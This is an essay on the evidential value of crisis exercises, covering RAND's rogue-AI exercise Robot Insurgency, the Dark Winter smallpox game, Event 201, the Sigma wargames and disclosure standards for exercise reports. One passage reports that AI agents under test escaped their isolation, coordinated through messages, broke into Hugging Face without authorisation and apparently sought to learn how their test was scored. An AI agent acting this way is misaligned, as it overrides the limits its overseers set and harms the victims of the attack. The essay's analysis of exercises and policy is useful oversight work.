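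Once each RAND scenario has been run enough times, Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends and use them to judge which policies would be best for the US government and others. More runs would give them a better idea of what officials want in such a crisis and why. But a hundred groups reasoning from the same premise provide no more evidence that it is true than one group does, so judging which policy is best would still need an estimate from outside the exercise of how likely the premise is.

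The formula also treats "false" as a single case, although a premise can be false in many ways. In the example, the −4 could be the average of two equally likely cases, one in which the same AI arrives a few years late and policy A is worth +6, and one in which it never arrives and A is worth −14. If better forecasts raised the probability of the late case from 50% to 80%, A would average +2 when the premise was false. A would then beat B whatever the value of p, assuming B was still worth +1. An exercise with the wrong date can therefore support a sound policy, provided the policy doesn't expire before the AI arrives.

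Some policies also change p. When RAND's participants ask what could have prevented the attack, they are discussing ways to make the premise less likely. To compare such policies, the official would need a separate value of p for each.

### When an option needs no probability

If one policy is better than all the alternatives whether or not the premise is true, the official can choose it without estimating p. People often call an option "no-regret" when it is only better than doing nothing. Policy B meets this weaker standard because it is worth +3 or +1. But if the probability of an attack is 70%, an official who chooses B because it is "no-regret" gives up a policy worth more than twice as much.

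The participants in Robot Insurgency used the term in another sense, for actions worth taking regardless of who had carried out the attack, which still assumes an attack. Stronger defences for critical infrastructure would probably be useful anyway, because criminals and foreign states already try to break into it. Isolating data centres that might be compromised makes sense only after something has gone wrong. A plan to neutralise dangerous robots costs little to write, but would cost far more if it required manufacturers to redesign their products.

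Even an option that looks sensible in every case may have drawbacks that participants overlook. Two of RAND's four groups discussed how the government could have put shutdown switches in many kinds of networked products before the crisis, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. If the government had a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city, an attacker could try to use it too. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines in case the software was compromised. That might make a remote attack harder, but someone would then have to reach each machine to switch it off.

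At the end of a session, an organiser could test participants' judgement that an option is no-regret. Half the participants would divide a fixed budget among the options assuming that rogue agents will attack within two years, and the other half would divide the same budget assuming that no such attack will happen in the next ten. If both halves gave generously to backup communications, for example, that would be some support for calling the option no-regret. If the second half gave it nothing, the case for it would depend on the premise.

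### What crisis games can establish

RAND researchers argued about what games can establish long before RAND ran any on AGI. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the issues were still relevant decades later and republished the exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

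Levine doubted that games were even a good source of hypotheses. He objected to invented history and to "ersatz people", players who don't share the characteristics of the leaders they represent. He also worried that many readers would take a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if the report's wording allowed it.

The economist Schelling defended games for what happens between the players. He counted an exercise as a game only if at least two separate groups made decisions without seeing each other's plans or information. Such groups can misread a signal, bluff, or make a threat that the other side doesn't notice. A person working alone can't produce a real misunderstanding, and neither can a team whose members share everything they know.

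Schelling also compared a designer to an artist who has hidden a face in a picture. The artist knows where the face is, so he has to show the picture to someone else to learn how hard it is to find.

Jones made the most modest case. He argued that a game could start from today's newspapers, and he conceded that games were far from perfect for deciding what forces and weapons a country would need. He later wrote in *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) that free-form games can't represent all the staff work in a real crisis, rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end, and don't allow detailed and rigorous comparison between games.

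Schelling's main defence applies better to Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise than to Robot Insurgency. Robot Insurgency has a single committee and a script, so it isn't a game by his definition. His point about the hidden face does apply to it, because only one of the four groups realised that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that everyone's plans depended on. This is some evidence that officials can easily miss the problem. The government can check its dependence on those networks whether or not it expects rogue AI.

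Levine and Schelling could both be right, because a game can uncover a misunderstanding that nobody had thought of and still lead to a report that misleads its readers. The risk is greatest when organisers use a discussion to decide what to buy. According to *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), RAND's crisis gamers hoped to infer military requirements from games, as well as to find common patterns of action and the constraints on decisions. A military requirement is a reason to spend money, so the case for it depends on how likely the crisis is.

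Smith and colleagues' report has a small example of the wording that worried Levine. Its summary states that "participants identified key capabilities needed" to respond to a rogue AI agent. The main text describes them only as capabilities that may be worth developing. Someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake what participants wanted for an established national need.

### Dark Winter

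On 22 and 23 June 2001, four American organisations ran Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) write in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that its purpose was to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in such an attack. The game covered 13 days, during which the disease spread from Oklahoma City to 25 states and 15 other countries, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whose predecessor was one of the four organisers. By the thirteenth day there were about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). The country was running out of vaccine, and federal and state officials disagreed about how to contain the disease.

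The exercise assumed that each infected person would infect ten others over several generations of the disease. Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* reports a projection of up to three million infections and one million deaths. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), objected that a patient had rarely infected more than two or three people. Smallpox isn't contagious until symptoms appear, and by then most patients feel too ill to leave their beds. Lane also called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that the sick would not be effectively isolated.

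The rate makes a large difference because it compounds. If 100 people start an outbreak and nobody contains it, the third generation has 2,700 new cases at a rate of three and 100,000 at a rate of ten.

Published estimates varied widely:

| Basis of the figure | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| Dark Winter's assumption | 10 |
| Outbreaks in 19th-century Europe | 3.5 to 6 |
| An outbreak in Nigeria in 1967 | 6.9 |
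| Outbreaks around the world after 1961 | 3 |
| 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War | Median 2, range 0 to 38 |

The last row comes from *Transmission Patterns of Smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), which looked at the first generation of each outbreak. Most of the outbreaks had fewer than five cases. The other three estimates come from earlier research that the review compares. They don't all measure the same thing, since the 19th-century figure is for a population with no immunity and no controls, while the postwar figures reflect whatever immunity and controls existed. The review warns against using any single number for policy because outbreaks differ so much with circumstances.

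Dark Winter's figure is easier to defend for the period before anyone recognises the disease. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001) reports that two British researchers, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, estimated 10 to 12 infections per case at that stage. They thought four to six was more likely for infections acquired in the community. Once health officials know about the outbreak, they can isolate patients and vaccinate their contacts, so a rate of ten over several generations is much harder to justify. Scientific American reports that supporters of mass vaccination point to exceptions. In the German town of Meschede in 1970, doctors quickly diagnosed an engineer with smallpox, but 19 other people became ill during his stay in hospital, including one who had only walked briefly into the lobby by mistake. The engineer had a cough, which is highly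 unusual in smallpox and made the virus much easier to catch.

O'Toole and Inglesby, two of the three who wrote about Dark Winter, also co-wrote *Rethinking Smallpox* (Weiss, Weiss and colleagues, 2004). The paper argues that policymakers had not adequately considered the consequences of a competent attack, and that governments should plan for a virus released as an aerosol or altered by bioengineering. Natural outbreaks are an imperfect guide to such an attack. This is a good reason to include a severe case in an exercise, but it doesn't show that ten is the most likely rate. Atlantic Storm, a 2005 smallpox exercise involving some of the same institutions, assumed a rate of three.

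Barrett, who argues that the label of bioterrorism distorts how people see the risk of disease, criticised Dark Winter for largely ignoring the social causes of a severe outbreak in Yugoslavia. The outbreak was severe partly because Kosovan Albanians were socially marginalised and had poor public health services. Officials who learn about it only as a story about a dangerous virus will think of vaccines but may overlook the need for clinics.

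Senior government officials took notice of the exercise. Sam Nunn, a former senator who had played the president, told a congressional hearing a month later that the country's lack of preparation was "a real emergency". In Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, Randall Larsen, one of the designers, said that the White House asked the team for a briefing about nine days after the attacks of 11 September. According to Scientific American, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to Dark Winter several times, and the government based its plan to vaccinate 10.5 million volunteers partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models.

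This is evidence that Dark Winter was part of the debate, but not of how much it changed policy. The anthrax letters sent that October gave officials a separate, strong reason to prepare for biological attacks.

The choice between vaccination plans depends partly on the disputed rate. Lane wanted to vaccinate about 40,000 emergency workers in advance, and then only people who had been in contact with a patient, since the vaccine still works up to four days after infection. His plan looks better than vaccinating millions in advance if the disease spreads slowly enough for health workers to trace contacts, and worse if it spreads quickly. But the vaccine occasionally causes serious harm, so mass vaccination would hurt some people even if no attack came. The choice therefore also depends on the probability of an attack, which neither side could get from the exercise.

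Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) used a lower transmission rate in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. They assumed that an attack infected 100 people and that each patient infected three others. In their model, health officials could stop the outbreak by isolating a quarter of the patients with clear symptoms each day, if vaccination also reduced transmission by at least a third. This would take a year, with about 4,200 cases. They concluded from historical data that a stockpile of 40 million doses should be enough. Their model and Dark Winter also assumed different attacks, so the transmission rate explains only part of the gap between their 4,200 cases in a year and Dark Winter's 16,000 in 13 days.

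Other findings from Dark Winter hardly depend on the transmission rate. If state and federal officials don't know who has the authority to close an airport, they need to settle that however fast the disease spreads. The exercise was better evidence for clarifying that authority than for any particular number of vaccine doses.

### Event 201

In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners ran Event 201, an exercise about a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Covid-19 appeared within months, and some people concluded that the organisers had predicted or even planned it. The centre replied in January 2020 that it had made no prediction, and that the figures it had used to model its fictional virus did not resemble those for the new one.

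Coronaviruses had already caused outbreaks of SARS and MERS, so choosing one for an exercise about a new respiratory disease was less remarkable than it looked. The organisers took a type of event that specialists already feared and made up the details. When the real event arrived, people noticed that it was the same type and overlooked the invented details.

The coincidence is also little help in judging whether the exercise was any good. That would require comparing the problems its participants identified with those that governments faced in 2020. The comparison would be worth making even if Covid-19 had been a strain of influenza.

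### AI premises and later events

Because of its title, *AI 2027* was easy to read as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, although its authors' median forecast was somewhat later. In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026 the project reported rapid growth in time horizons, which tends to bring such dates forward again.

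April 2027 is six months away, so nobody knows yet whether the exercise's starting premise will come true on time. Until then, each change in the forecast affects how much weight the exercise's results deserve. In the earlier example, an official who lowers her probability of the premise from 50% to 30% should switch from policy A to policy B, even though neither policy has changed. Organisers writing a report in 2025 can't make that adjustment for her, but they can state the probability they had in mind so that she can replace it with her own.

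By contrast, the fast pace that Intelligence Rising's designers chose for the game proved more accurate than they had expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that, even after several years of rapid progress, they find it hard to accept what would follow if it continued "at a similar or accelerated pace, as modelled in our game". This supports their decision to make players consider fast progress. But they are judging their own game, and when they wrote, nobody had yet developed the radically transformative AI that decides most games. An accurate pace in the early turns doesn't make the conflicts in the final turn more likely.

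Robot Insurgency has the closest real counterpart. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings that month. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had supposedly isolated about 1,200 of them from each other. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

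| | Robot Insurgency | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 11 to 13 July 2026 |
| Who ran the agents | Nobody | OpenAI, in a test whose limits they broke |
| Target | Vehicles, robots, factories, water and power | One technology company |
| Time before the cause was known | A week | About a week after the attack ended |
| Motive | Unknown | Mainly to understand how the test was scored, in METR's view |
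| Containment | The agents had already spread worldwide | OpenAI moved to contain them |

In both cases, many AI agents attacked computer systems without anyone having told them to, and the victims didn't immediately know who was responsible. RAND's participants had said they would need a quick way to trace an attack by AI agents, and had suggested working with AI companies because those companies had the expertise. In July the developer identified the agents, which supports the suggestion but raises the question of what the government would do if a developer were slow to look or reluctant to tell anyone.

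The differences are at least as important for policy. OpenAI could contain its agents because it was running them, whereas nobody could switch off the agents in Robot Insurgency. METR could study the real agents' reasoning and messages to work out what they were trying to do, while RAND's participants had no such records and asked for an analysis of the AI's psychology. The real attack also does not support plans for fighting agents that have seized factories.

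Robot Insurgency was wrong as a forecast, because nothing on that scale happened by early 2026, but it looks like a better example of a type of risk since July than it did before. An official might now reasonably think it more likely that agents will attack without authorisation, but hardly more likely that they will spread worldwide.

### Why one match proves little

Organisers write many scenarios, and one of them is likely to resemble a real event sooner or later. RAND's series had nine scenarios in about a year. If each had an independent 10% chance of resembling some event by luck within a given period, a useless method would still have a 61% chance of producing at least one match. If a good method would produce a match 80% of the time, an observer who started with 50% confidence that the method was good should raise it only to 57% after seeing one.

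People also decide what counts as a match after the event. An attack by AI agents on a company resembles Robot Insurgency if the feature that matters is agents acting on their own, but not if it is agents taking over factories. An organiser could avoid this by writing down beforehand which features a real event would need to count as a match. The organiser could also count the misses, because people remember the scenario that resembled the news and forget the eight that didn't.

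The Sigma wargames on Vietnam, played from 1962 to 1967, are a more convincing success than a single game that matched later events. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American bombing campaign repeatedly led to a costly quagmire in the games, with serious political consequences at home and abroad. The players, rules and scenario all changed between games, so the result can't have come from one facilitator or one odd dice roll. But there is little evidence that the games changed important American decisions. Dark Winter seems to have had a more receptive audience, even though its premise was disputed.

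The Sigma games also produced a finding that events could test, beyond the assumption that there would be a war in Vietnam. The games indicated that if the United States bombed North Vietnam, the bombing wouldn't win the war. The United States then bombed North Vietnam, so people could compare the result with the games. But this was only one war, and games run by the same government may share mistakes that changing the players wouldn't reveal.

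For Robot Insurgency, the equivalent test would compare what participants did with what officials do in real incidents. After each attack by AI agents, RAND could ask officials what information they wanted first, which options they considered and what they wished they had prepared. If their answers repeatedly resembled those from the exercise, and differed from what a group of experts would have listed without playing, that would be good evidence that the exercise had taught RAND something.

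### What a report should disclose

Several older exercises made their assumptions easy to inspect. The Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001) is the final script of the exercise of that name, with the briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video clips that players received. It states that it contains what players were told, not what they decided, so a reader can't mistake the writers' story for the players' choices. For Clade X, a later pandemic exercise, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published background material on its epidemic model. The material states, for example, that the model introduced between one and seven cases into each of 300 large cities to represent international travel.

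Atlantic Storm gave its players the assumptions during the exercise. At 9:15 a.m. they received the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Assumptions* (2005), a handout on how smallpox spreads. It explains that the designers needed figures for the disease's spread and death toll to make a final video of one possible outcome, and that the players might not have chosen what the designers expected. At the end, players received the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC's *Atlantic Storm Scenario Planning Assumptions* (2005), which set out the premise and background.

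Disclosure also lets other researchers repeat an exercise with a different premise. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider argues for publishing a game's full design and data so that others can replicate it, and says that this is rarely done for defence games. Some defence games have to stay secret because they use classified information. There is usually less reason for secrecy in exercises about an imaginary AI, although organisers who want to reuse a scenario may prefer to delay publishing the briefing.

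Smith and colleagues disclose a good deal about Robot Insurgency, including who funded it, how they recruited participants and the mix of officials and analysts in each run. They also mention making small changes between runs to the scenario and the proposed courses of action. To judge the recommendations, readers would also need the exact wording each group received, because a list of proposed actions can shape what participants ask for.

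For an exercise with a fixed AI premise, a report should include:

- the premise and briefings in full, with any changes or rulings made during play
- the organisers' own probability for the premise, the date they estimated it and their reasons, or a statement that they have no estimate
- any assumption they made faster, stronger or more dangerous than they expect, and why
- who played, who declined and why, and how likely the players thought the premise was
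- how the organisers decided the results of players' actions
- who paid for the exercise, and whether they influenced the scenario or the findings
- for each recommendation, which parts of the premise it depends on and whether anyone considered its costs if the premise is false

The last item takes the most work, but a report can include it with the recommendation. "The government needs a way to shut down robots remotely" leaves out the premise. A better version would be: "All four groups wanted a way to shut down robots, assuming that AI agents had taken control of them. We did not ask whether they would pay for it if that were unlikely."
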